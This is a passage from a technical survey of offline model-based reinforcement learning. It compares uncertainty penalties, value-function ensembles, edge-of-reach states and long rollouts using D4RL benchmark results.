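MOBILE and MOMBO both have average scores of about 80, compared with about 68 for MOPO. MOMBO learns faster than MOBILE. Its score averaged over the whole of training was 70.5, compared with 67.7 for MOBILE and 57.5 for MOPO.

MOPO's average here is almost twice the average published in 2020. Akgül and colleagues used a newer version of the datasets and took most of MOPO's results from the logs of a later implementation, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, even for the same method.

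Akgül and colleagues also checked how often each penalty was at least as large as the actual error of the Bellman update, which the guarantee by Jin and colleagues requires for every state and action. Averaged over the datasets, the penalty was large enough in 6 per cent of cases for MOPO, 33 per cent for MOBILE and 41 per cent for MOMBO. On the medium-replay data for Hopper, MOBILE's penalty was large enough only 3 per cent of the time, but the policy still scored 105. The guarantee therefore can't explain why these policies succeed. They probably succeed because a penalty can be too small everywhere and still lead the policy to avoid the worst actions.

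### COMBO and RAMBO: caution without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced COMBO in 2021 because they considered uncertainty estimates unreliable for deep networks. COMBO trains an environment model as MOPO does but leaves the predicted rewards unchanged. It adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of simulated states and actions and raises those of recorded ones. If the critic values a recorded action at 50 and a simulated one at 60, this term narrows or reverses the gap, unless the simulated rewards raise the simulated action's value again. COMBO therefore needs no measure of disagreement, but it may also lower the values of simulated steps that the model predicts correctly.

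RAMBO, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), makes the environment model itself pessimistic. It trains the model both to predict the recorded steps accurately and to make the current policy's value as low as possible. In the corridor example, no recording shows what happens after a step up from the top cell, so the model can predict a bad outcome there, and the policy learns to go down. Where there are many recordings, training for accuracy keeps the model's predictions close to the data.

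Both methods still require someone to choose a weight. In COMBO it sets how strongly the critic lowers simulated values, and in RAMBO it sets how much model accuracy can be traded for pessimism.

On the same 12 tasks, Akgül and colleagues cite average scores of 66.8 for COMBO and 67.7 for RAMBO. Both are far above MOPO's 2020 average, about the same as its later one, and well below the averages of MOBILE and MOMBO. So the results don't support abandoning uncertainty estimates in general. But the differences between individual datasets are large. In a comparison by Ni and colleagues, COMBO scored 97 to MOPO's 63 on the medium data for Hopper, but only 56 to MOPO's 86 on the medium-replay data for Walker2d.

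### Scores in 2026

Ni and colleagues (2026) compare 16 methods on the 12 datasets. *VIPO* has the highest average, 83.6. It uses value estimates to improve the environment model during training, on the grounds that heuristic measures of uncertainty can be unreliable. MOBILE, from 2023, averages 80.0 in the same comparison, and MOPO averages 70.3. Ni and colleagues' own method, which doesn't reduce rewards to account for uncertainty, averages 80.1.

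Progress on this benchmark has therefore been slow since 2023, partly because some datasets leave little room for improvement. Several methods score above 110 on the medium-expert data for Hopper and Walker2d, where 100 is expert level, but the best score on random data for any robot is 45. Single results also vary so much that small differences between averages mean little. For example, Ni and colleagues' method had the best score on the medium data for Walker2d, 106, but with a standard deviation of 23 over six training runs.

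### Results beyond walking and running

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented ten offline methods in a common style and evaluated them again. The methods included the model-based MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, simple copying, and ReBRAC, which has no environment model and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The table gives average scores from the tests on the robots. The "expert" datasets contain only recordings of an expert policy, and the original papers on the three model-based methods often left them out.

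| Method | 12 usual datasets | 3 expert datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 40 | 104 |
| MOReL | 37 | 24 |
| COMBO | 48 | 42 |
| MOPO | 54 | 40 |
| ReBRAC | 70 | 109 |

MOReL clearly beat MOPO in 2020 but now scores well below it and no better than copying the actions in the data. COMBO scored 3 on the medium data for Hopper, while Ni and colleagues list 97. Differences in code, settings or datasets could be the cause, but results that vary this much are weak evidence for any particular design.

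All three model-based methods did much worse than copying on the expert data, probably because experts rarely stumble, so the model learns little about what happens when a robot does. If the ensemble members' predictions also differ too little in such states, a penalty based on their disagreement can't keep the policy away from those states.

Jackson and colleagues then tested the methods on other kinds of tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand that handles a pen. On each of these datasets, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower among the ten methods and did not beat copying. In the papers that introduced these three methods, the D4RL tests used only tasks with walking and running robots. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the methods' settings are overfitted to those tasks.

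Performance also depends on how the policy is trained. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's environment model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the older model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions thus also appears to help, whatever the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is.

They also point out that model-based methods usually get a rule from the simulator for when an episode ends, for example when the robot falls over. A program that has only recordings wouldn't normally have this rule.

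### Choosing λ

Most of the benchmark scores have a more general weakness, which is that researchers chose the settings by testing policies in the true environment. A program limited to recordings can't do this. For MOPO, the researchers tried four combinations of λ and rollout length on most datasets, with three training runs each. Ni and colleagues tune two other settings for each dataset in the same way, which they call common practice.

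Tuning raises scores in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose four settings are equally good, with a true average score of 50, and chance changes each measured score by about 10 points. The best of the four measured scores will then average about 60. Repeating the best-scoring setting with new training runs would remove this effect.

The second effect is that the tests show which setting suits each dataset, and new runs would not remove it. If λ = 1 scores 80 on one dataset and 40 on another, and λ = 5 does the reverse, then tuning for each dataset gives an average of 80, but using either value for both gives 60. In earlier results from Lu and colleagues, the average rose from 49 with a single set of settings to 65 after a full search for each dataset, which suggests how large the two effects can be together.

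Ni and colleagues measured the effect of λ by adding a penalty to their own method. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the dataset, so that a given λ means roughly the same thing on every dataset. On the 12 usual datasets, the average score was about 80 for λ = 0.04 and λ = 0.2, then fell to 73 for λ = 1 and 57 for λ = 5. Even with this normalisation, the best λ depended on the task. On the medium data for Hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but on four maze tasks, the average was 43 without a penalty and at most 12 with any of the four values of λ.

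One can't choose λ by the return that the environment model predicts either, because a policy that exploits the model's errors would look best, and the penalty is meant to prevent such exploitation.

Jackson and colleagues propose reporting how much testing a method needs. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They simulated a user who has eight of these policies and may test them for a limited number of episodes. The user picks the next policy to test by a standard rule that favours policies that have done well or had few tests. The resulting curve shows the true average score of the policy the user would choose after each number of test episodes. Most published scores correspond to the far end of such a curve, where testing is unlimited.

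Testing each policy only a few times can even mislead the user. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while another scores 100 in 40 per cent of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 70. A user who tests each once and picks the higher scorer will choose the worse policy 40 per cent of the time. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor" policies among those trained with ReBRAC. As a result, adding tests sometimes led to a worse choice at first.

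Akgül and colleagues also object to tuning penalties by trial and error. They therefore compared MOPO, MOBILE and MOMBO with one shared, fixed penalty weight on datasets that mix random behaviour with a small share of better behaviour. When that share was 1 per cent, MOMBO averaged 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9. The methods rank similarly on the usual datasets, which suggests that tuning alone doesn't explain the advantage of measuring uncertainty about value.

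### A set of policies in place of one λ

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against fixing λ during offline training when a program first learns from recordings and then continues learning in the real environment. In its experiments, the most cautious policy did best when the real task was the same as the recorded one, but the policy with the highest predicted return did best when the dynamics and the reward had changed. The same reversal appeared in four settings with different tasks and data.

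Its method, HiP3, treats high predicted return and low uncertainty as two separate goals and trains a pool of policies with different balances between them. It discards a policy if another is at least as good on both goals and better on one.

Training one policy for each of several values of λ would be simpler but can miss useful compromises. For example, three policies might have predicted returns of 100, 50 and 20 and total uncertainties of 10, 5 and 0. After the penalty, their returns are 100 − 10λ, 50 − 5λ and 20. The first is highest for λ below 8 and the third for λ above 8, so no value of λ makes the second policy the best, even though it has a higher return than the third and half the uncertainty of the first. HiP3 avoids this by aiming for a given ratio between the two goals instead of maximising a weighted sum.

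In the real environment, HiP3 chooses a policy from the pool at every step, based on the current state and the rewards so far, and continues to train that policy. The paper reports that HiP3 had the best average results of the methods it compared, on both unchanged and changed D4RL tasks.

HiP3 therefore postpones the choice of λ until real feedback is available. This suits a robot if some poor attempts are acceptable, but a hospital that must commit to a dosing policy before treating anyone would still have to pick one policy from the pool.

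## Benchmark experiments with ensembles of value functions

An ensemble can also measure uncertainty without an environment model. The program trains several value functions on the same recordings and uses a cautious summary of their estimates, either the lowest estimate or the mean minus a multiple of the spread.

Methods without an environment model avoid errors from simulated steps, but they can still overestimate values. The Bellman update needs the value of the action that the current policy would take in the next state, and the recordings may not contain that action. The policy tends to pick actions whose estimated values are too high, and the update then passes the error back to earlier states.

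### Why taking the minimum is a penalty

In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced a method for programs that can still collect data. It trains two value functions and uses the lower estimate in the Bellman update. The lower estimate equals the mean of the two minus half the difference between them, so the reduction depends on how much they disagree. Estimates of 50 and 60 have a mean of 55 and give 50, whereas two estimates of 55 give 55.

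If N estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is μ − c(N)σ, where c(N) depends only on N:

| Members | c(N) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

The number of members therefore has the same role as λ. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that c(N) grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 log N). Going from 10 members to 500 only doubles the penalty. But every Bellman update applies the penalty again. With 10 members, γ = 0.99 and a spread of 0.2 at every step, the value falls by about 30.

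### SAC-N and EDAC

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested how well taking the minimum of the ensemble's value estimates works by itself. Their method, SAC-N, is ordinary SAC with N value functions instead of two. On the medium data for HalfCheetah, an ensemble of ten penalized random actions much more than recorded ones, and adding members widened the gap.

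The table shows average D4RL scores for the three walking and running robots. CQL lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises the values of recorded actions, much as COMBO does. EDAC is a version of SAC-N that needs fewer ensemble members. The "full-replay" data contain everything recorded while a policy was learning to perform at expert level.

| Data | SAC, 2 members | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
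|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Medium | 19 | 63 | 85 | 87 |
| Medium-replay | 3 | 69 | 81 | 83 |
| Medium-expert | 10 | 100 | 111 | 111 |
| Expert | 0 | 104 | 108 | 111 |
| Full-replay | 52 | 91 | 94 | 97 |

SAC-N and EDAC both average about 76 on the 12 usual datasets, between MOPO (70) and MOBILE (80) in the comparison by Ni and colleagues, although neither SAC-N nor EDAC uses an environment model. SAC-N and EDAC also do well on expert data, where MOReL averaged only 50 in the same paper.

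SAC-N used 10 members for HalfCheetah, 20 to 100 for Walker2d and 200 to 500 for Hopper. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N's need for a large ensemble as a drawback.

An and colleagues traced this need to the slopes of the value functions. Suppose every member values a recorded action at 50, and the action is then changed slightly in an untried direction. If three members' estimates are now 52.9, 53.0 and 53.1, the minimum is 52.9, and the policy moves towards the untried action. If the estimates are 53, 49 and 48, the minimum is 48, and the policy does not move. When the members' slopes all point the same way, the members always barely disagree in some direction. Taking the minimum over a very large ensemble makes up for this, because it in effect subtracts a larger multiple of the small spread from the mean.

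EDAC instead adds a loss term that penalises members whose slopes at recorded actions point in similar directions. This reduced the number of members to 50 for Hopper and 10 for the other two robots. With 50 members on the medium data for Hopper, the score was 7 without the term and 102 with it. But on random data the term lowered the score from 25 to 7, so An and colleagues switched it off there.

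They also tried to increase the members' disagreement about recorded actions directly. On the expert data for Walker2d, this gave a return of at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. A larger spread is useful only if it separates unfamiliar actions from familiar ones, and in one such run it separated them less clearly than EDAC's did. The standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC.

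Both methods were less successful with a simulated robot hand. EDAC scored 52 and SAC-N scored 10 when trained on 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen. Both scored close to zero on most of the other hand tasks.

An and colleagues chose N from 5 to 20 for most HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets but from 100 to 1,000 for Hopper. Jackson and colleagues object to this kind of tuning because a method with different ranges of settings for different tasks is in effect several methods. They add that scores are often not comparable between papers that did different amounts of tuning. This also applies to the comparison with MOBILE above.

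### Shared and independent training targets

In SAC-N and EDAC, all members learn from the same target, which uses the minimum of their estimates. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this is a mistake. In their method, MSG, each member computes its target from its own estimate of the next action's value. Only the policy uses a cautious estimate, which is the members' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

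The two-weight model from the theory section shows the difference. Two members predict a value of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₂ randomly initialized to −1 in one and 1 in the other. The only recorded action is (1,0), with a reward of 1, the policy's next action is (0,1), and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The members predict values of −1 and 1 for the next action, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

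With a shared target of 1 + 0.9 × (0 − 1) = 0.1, both members learn w₁ = 0.1. With independent targets, they learn 0.1 and 1.9. At the recorded action (1,0), the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.1 in both cases.

The results differ at the untried action (−1,0), whose value would be −1 without pessimism. Under shared targets, both members predict −0.1, so the cautious estimate is also −0.1, higher than without pessimism. The shared penalty lowered w₁, which raised the value of every action with a negative x₁. The members' predictions couldn't differ, because both were trained on the same target. Under independent targets, the members predict −0.1 and −1.9, and the cautious estimate is −1.9.

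Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, shared targets can turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus, while independent targets cannot. They also simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear value functions, and at least one action received a bonus in 221 of them.

They then tested MSG on D4RL mazes, where a four-legged robot has to learn to reach a distant goal from recordings of arbitrary paths. On the two large mazes, MSG averaged 72 with 64 ensemble members and 52.5 with four. IQL, the best earlier method they cite, averaged 44. Versions of MSG with shared targets failed completely at both ensemble sizes, even though they differ from MSG in only two lines of code.

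The evidence is less clear for walking and running robots. With four members, a shared minimum did as well as independent targets, but a shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single value function. With 64 members, the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. Yet SAC-N, which also uses a shared minimum, did very well on these robots, with the number of members tuned for each. Shared targets can therefore work if the penalty happens to suit the task, but the theorem is a reason not to rely on them.

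MSG often needs an extra term like CQL's, especially when the data contain only expert behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can't evaluate bad actions if the data contain none.

### The cost of large ensembles

An and colleagues found that 500 members took only about twice as long to train as two, because a graphics processor can run many small networks in parallel. Memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. Ghasemipour and colleagues, with an older processor and different code, found that 64 separate members made training about nine times slower than one. They expect the computational demands to become a major bottleneck for large networks, such as those that process images or language.

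They therefore tried three designs that need less computation because the members share most of their weights. With 64 members, the fastest of these trained at 88 per cent of the speed of a single network. These designs were competitive on the simpler robot tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another weight-sharing design for the same reason.

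Several methods from 2026 use ten members or fewer. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports similar final scores with two and four members on two HalfCheetah datasets. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that gains level off beyond a modest number of members. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a method for learning under safety limits, three members did better than one on a walking robot, but five and ten added little. The robot results agree with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues, who saw no gain on robots from increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 members. These robot results don't show that small ensembles are enough for large mazes.

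Shared pessimistic targets are also still used. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten members on one target, which subtracts their spread multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.5 on most tasks but 0, meaning no penalty, on mazes with a humanoid robot.

Other researchers look for alternatives to adding members. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) uses larger training batches, which make the penalty on unfamiliar actions strong enough much earlier in training. *UNIQ* proposes spending the computation on calibrating the penalty instead. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains without an ensemble and replaces the maximisation in the Bellman update with constraints, so that the update no longer picks out the largest error. It also shows how much other methods depend on their ensembles. For example,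 ReBRAC, which did well in the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, uses two value functions and got worse on some tasks with only one.

### Carrying model disagreement into value

Value uncertainty can also come from an ensemble of environment models, since each model implies its own value for a policy. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, derived an equation for the variance of these values:

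U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² · average of U(s′)

Here U(s) is the variance of the value of state s across the plausible models, and u(s) is the part that comes from uncertainty about the next step. The equation has the form of a Bellman update, with γ² in place of γ because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

Earlier versions of the equation gave only an upper bound on the variance, because they didn't account correctly for the randomness of the environment itself. In a small example by Luis and colleagues, the true variance is 15.7 and the earlier bound is 21.3.

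The equation adds variances, whereas MOPO adds a penalty at every step. If u(s) is 1 everywhere and γ = 0.99, U is about 49, so the standard deviation of the value is about 7. Adding one standard deviation per step, with the same discounting, would give 99. MOPO's penalty can therefore be far too pessimistic when errors in different states are unrelated. Luis and colleagues assume that they are, and that an episode never visits a state twice. Neural networks violate the first assumption because they generalise from one state to another. If all the errors have a common cause, they add up instead of partly cancelling, and 99 is closer to the truth.

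Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to offline learning in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. They trained one value function per environment model, using only that model's rollouts. The standard estimate of one-step uncertainty measures how much the average value function varies between the next states that the models predict. In practice, this estimate was often only about 0.001, even where the value functions differed widely. If one value function rises from 40 to 60 over those states and another falls from 60 to 40, the average is 50 throughout and the estimate is zero. The researchers therefore replaced it with the variance across the value functions, and reported better offline results than with other uncertainty estimates.

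### Learning the degree of pessimism

All these methods have a weight that someone must choose, whether it is λ, a multiple of the spread or the number of members. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust it during training. Their target uses

mean of Q − β · average distance between two members

With two members and β = 0.5, the penalized value estimate equals the smaller of the two members' estimates. For a fixed β, the expected penalty doesn't grow with the number of members, so adding members improves the estimate of the spread without making the policy more cautious.

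To learn β, the program compares the target r + γQ(s′,a′) with the current estimate Q(s,a) for the stored action. It increases β if the targets are higher on average and reduces it if they are lower. Cetin and Celiktutan found that the error in the values varied between tasks, between stages of training and even between repeated runs, so no fixed β could cancel it. On a simulated humanoid, their method was more than nine times faster than SAC at reaching a return of 5,000.

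In that experiment the program could collect new data. The method assumes that its value estimates for stored actions are about right, which is riskier with a fixed dataset. Suppose the recorded action and the next one both have a true value of 100 but are estimated at 200. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 199, which is lower than the estimate, so the program reduces β even though both estimates are 100 too high. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that such errors can spread into the comparison, and they leave offline learning to future work.

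### What each kind of ensemble detects

Ensembles of environment models and of value functions can miss different errors. Suppose a single environment model wrongly predicts level floor where a staircase begins. Ten value functions trained on its rollouts will agree on a high value there, because they learn from the same false data. Several environment models might disagree about the staircase. Conversely, the environment models may agree on which state an action leads to when no value function has trained on that state, and then only the value functions can disagree.

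The effect of a value ensemble also depends on where its training data come from. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that EDAC, which learns only from recordings, penalises any next action that differs much from the recorded behaviour. Value functions that learn from simulated rollouts, as in the paper's own method, RAVL, also train on the policy's new actions. The penalty then falls mainly on states that rollouts reach only at their last step, and the policy is freer to depart from the recorded behaviour.

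In the same paper, the penalties from environment models correlate positively with the spread of the value functions, probably because both grow with distance from the data. A benchmark score alone therefore can't show which kind of error a penalty prevented.

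## Experiments that supply a perfect model or remove the penalty

If an uncertainty penalty works by keeping the policy away from the environment model's errors, training with a perfect model shouldn't require one. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the usual training loop unchanged, so the policy still learned from short rollouts that started at recorded states.

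With the true simulator, the ensemble members' predictions do not differ. The simulated robots have no randomness, so there is also no noise to predict. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are therefore all zero, and Sims and colleagues use one set of runs to represent every method of this kind.

The table shows D4RL scores. RAVL is the paper's own method, described below.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
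|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
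| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

A perfect model made the results much worse on most datasets, and the average score over all nine fell from 97 to 39. Only HalfCheetah avoided a large drop, with no loss on the medium-replay data and little on the medium data. The paper reports the same score and spread for these two datasets, so one may be a copying error.

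Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in different proportions, using the medium-expert data for Walker2d. They tried values of λ up to 200, but MOPO still failed as the blend approached the true predictions.

### Edge-of-reach states

The cause is where the rollouts stop. Suppose every rollout starts from the recorded state A and lasts two steps. One rollout goes from A to B to C, and another from A to C to D. No policy can get from A to D in one step. The program stores the steps A to B, B to C, A to C, and C to D.

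The Bellman update uses each stored step to correct the value of the state where the step starts. The target includes the value of the next state. The program therefore corrects its values for A and B, and also for C, where one rollout ends but the other continues. No stored step starts at D, so the program never corrects D's value, though it uses that value to train C's.

Suppose all rewards are 0, so every state is worth 0, but the untrained network assigns D a value of 10. With γ = 0.9, C's value becomes 9 and A's becomes 8.1, and the policy learns to head for D. A program that could act for a whole episode would reach D, try some actions there and correct its value towards 0. Here every rollout ends on arrival at D, so the error remains however many rollouts the program simulates.

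If the program kept a separate entry for each state, the error would stay the same size. But in a neural network, raising the value of C usually raises the values of similar states. If D's estimate always stays 1.2 times as high as C's, each update multiplies C's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 300 updates, it has grown about ten-billion-fold. When Sims and colleagues trained without a penalty on the medium-expert data for Walker2d, the estimated values passed 10 billion.

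They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but none can reach it earlier. Such states should be common, because an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and MOPO's rollouts last one or five. With one-step rollouts, every state that a policy can reach outside the dataset is edge-of-reach. RAVL's rollouts lasted five steps on the HalfCheetah datasets in the table and one step on the Hopper and Walker2d datasets. If the runs without RAVL used the same lengths, the longer rollouts may partly explain why HalfCheetah suffered least.

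Offline methods without an environment model have a similar problem because their targets use actions that do not appear in the dataset. Rollouts solve this for the states they pass through, since the program can simulate any action from those states. The problem remains for states from which the program never simulates an action.

### Correcting 0.4 per cent of states

To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a task simple enough to know the right values. The state is a point in a plane, and adding the action to it gives the next state. Rollouts start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The program uses the true dynamics throughout.

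Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to shift toward untried states and actions, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of reward.

The researchers then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4 per cent of the states in training, and the policy learned the task. Since nothing else had changed, wrong values at these few states must have caused the failure. This remedy isn't available in practice, because the correct values are unknown.

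### RAVL: caution about values

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) keeps the short rollouts but removes the penalty from the reward. It takes the minimum over ten value functions, or 30 on one dataset, and uses EDAC's extra term to keep them different from one another. This mainly lowers the values of edge-of-reach states, which none of the value functions was trained on. In the two-dimensional task, the spread of their estimates was much larger on these states than on others, and RAVL did about as well as training with the corrected values.

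On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averages 94 with the learned model and 96 with the true simulator, so it is the only one of the two approaches that doesn't depend on the model being wrong. On all 12 usual datasets with a learned model, it averages 77, compared with 80 for MOBILE and 76 for EDAC. Its lead over EDAC comes from HalfCheetah.

RAVL still needs adjustment when the model changes. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of the extra term for the true simulator, raising it from 1 to 200 on the Walker2d medium-expert data. They couldn't do the same for the penalised methods, because λ has no effect when the uncertainty is zero.

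### What the penalties were preventing

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on model uncertainty succeed largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the members of a model ensemble also disagree, so a penalty meant for model errors also lowers the values of these states.

The perfect-model experiment can't establish this by itself. It shows that the training loop fails even without model error, but a learned model could cause a second failure. Runs with a learned model and no penalty give more direct evidence. A value of 10 billion with γ = 0.99 would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards that the policy collected in the model were below 10 and about the same as in the real environment (3.96 in both cases for the medium-expert data on Walker2d). So false rewards didn't cause the explosion. RAVL's scores with the learned model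 also support the conclusion, because its value functions all train on the same simulated steps, and their estimates should differ little on a step that the model gets wrong.

The correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is weaker evidence. MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions had a correlation of 0.49 on one Hopper dataset, 0.43 on one Walker2d dataset and 0.27 on one HalfCheetah dataset. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. MOPO's own test with the true model error as the penalty is also inconclusive, because the true error tends to grow with distance from the data too.

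Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, so there was little model error for a penalty to guard against. On a harder benchmark, where the program sees only images, they kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside RAVL because it improved the results, so both problems can occur in the same task.

The argument also fits MOReL less well than MOPO. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL's rollouts last up to 500 steps, which leaves far fewer states just beyond their reach. When Kidambi and colleagues removed MOReL's threshold on Hopper, the model overestimated the policy's return, and model error is the more likely explanation.

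### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

If short rollouts create the problem, longer ones might solve it. According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, short rollouts rely heavily on biased value estimates, whose errors accumulate over a long task, but long rollouts accumulate the model's own errors.

 That 2025 paper is about long and complex tasks, where both effects are at their worst.

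Ni and colleagues agree with the diagnosis of edge-of-reach states but draw a different lesson from it, which is to make rollouts as long as the model allows. After H simulated steps, the target for the first state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H · (value of the last state)

An error in the last value is therefore multiplied by γ^H before it reaches the first state. With γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of the error remains after a rollout of five steps, 53 per cent after 64 steps, and less than 1 per cent after 512 steps. The rest of the target consists of simulated rewards, which do less harm than the value estimate if the model is reasonably accurate.

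Their method, NEUBAY, applies the idea from the slot-machine test to larger tasks. It trains a policy with memory to maximise its average return over an ensemble of 100 models, each treated as a possible world with a probability of 1 per cent. MOPO draws a new member at every step, but NEUBAY keeps the same member for a whole rollout, so earlier steps give the policy information about which world it is in. For example, a robot whose first steps on an unfamiliar floor go badly can change its gait for the rest of the episode.

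### What keeps long rollouts stable

NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble members disagree more than they do on any recorded step. Unlike MOReL, it applies no penalty at that point, and the target still includes the estimated value of the last state. Three quarters of rollouts typically end within 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset, and the longest rollouts last at least 256 steps on nearly all tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

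The environment models also use layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed overall size at every step. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so over H steps it can move at most H times that limit. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions without layer normalisation diverged after about ten steps.

Ensemble size matters more here than in most of the earlier experiments. On the usual 12 D4RL datasets, the average score was 80 with 100 members, 72 with 20 and 66 with five.

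The most informative result concerns the stopping rule. Ni and colleagues compared thresholds set at different percentiles of the disagreement on recorded steps:

| Threshold | Average score, 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Largest recorded disagreement | 80.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |

The strictest threshold gave the worst policies, and their estimated values were far above their actual returns. If model errors were the main danger, a stricter threshold should have been safer. The result therefore supports the account by Sims and colleagues, and it comes from a learned model and a different training method.

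The same results give less support to the idea that the policy succeeds by working out which world it is in. Removing the policy's memory lowered the average score on these 12 datasets only from 80 to 76, and raised it from 65 to 67 on a second set of robot datasets. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where removing it lowered the average over four tasks from 43 to 1.

NEUBAY also includes some caution. Its targets use the lower of two value estimates drawn from ten. On 11 of the 12 datasets, recorded steps had a weight of 50 or 80 per cent in training, compared with 5 per cent in MOPO. Ni and colleagues describe this weight as a soft way to limit trust in the model. By "without explicit conservatism" they mean that nothing in the method deliberately lowers the rewards or values of unfamiliar actions.

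### Where it wins and loses

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets, including some from NeoRL and from D4RL's Adroit (robot-hand) and AntMaze (maze) tasks. NeoRL uses the same three robots as the usual D4RL datasets, but its recordings come from policies that vary their actions less.

| Benchmark | MOBILE | NEUBAY | Best earlier model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.0 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
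| NeoRL walking and running | 60.7 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 20.8 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 0.0 or 28.9, in two versions | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY thus does about as well on average as a good penalised method, but it does well on different datasets. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with poor recorded behaviour, and on five of the seven with mediocre but varied behaviour. On random data for Walker2d it scored 34, where the earlier best was 28. On imitated demonstrations of a hand using a hammer, it scored 14, where the earlier best was 5. On similar data for handling a pen, it scored 91, above the best earlier model-based method (74) but below ReBRAC (103), which has no environment model.

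It was among the best on only three of the 15 datasets with mediocre and narrow behaviour. With human demonstrations of the pen task, it scored 21, compared with 103 for ReBRAC. In the two largest mazes, it almost never reached the goal, while the best method scored about 60. Narrow data give the ensemble little basis for representing the possible worlds.

A penalty sometimes helped in such cases, raising the score from 21 to 36 on the human pen data and from 24.5 to 48 on random data for Hopper. But heavy penalties seriously hurt performance on six of eight datasets with poor behaviour. Ni and colleagues recommend adding a penalty where safety is critical, since their policy may try unfamiliar actions to find out what happens.

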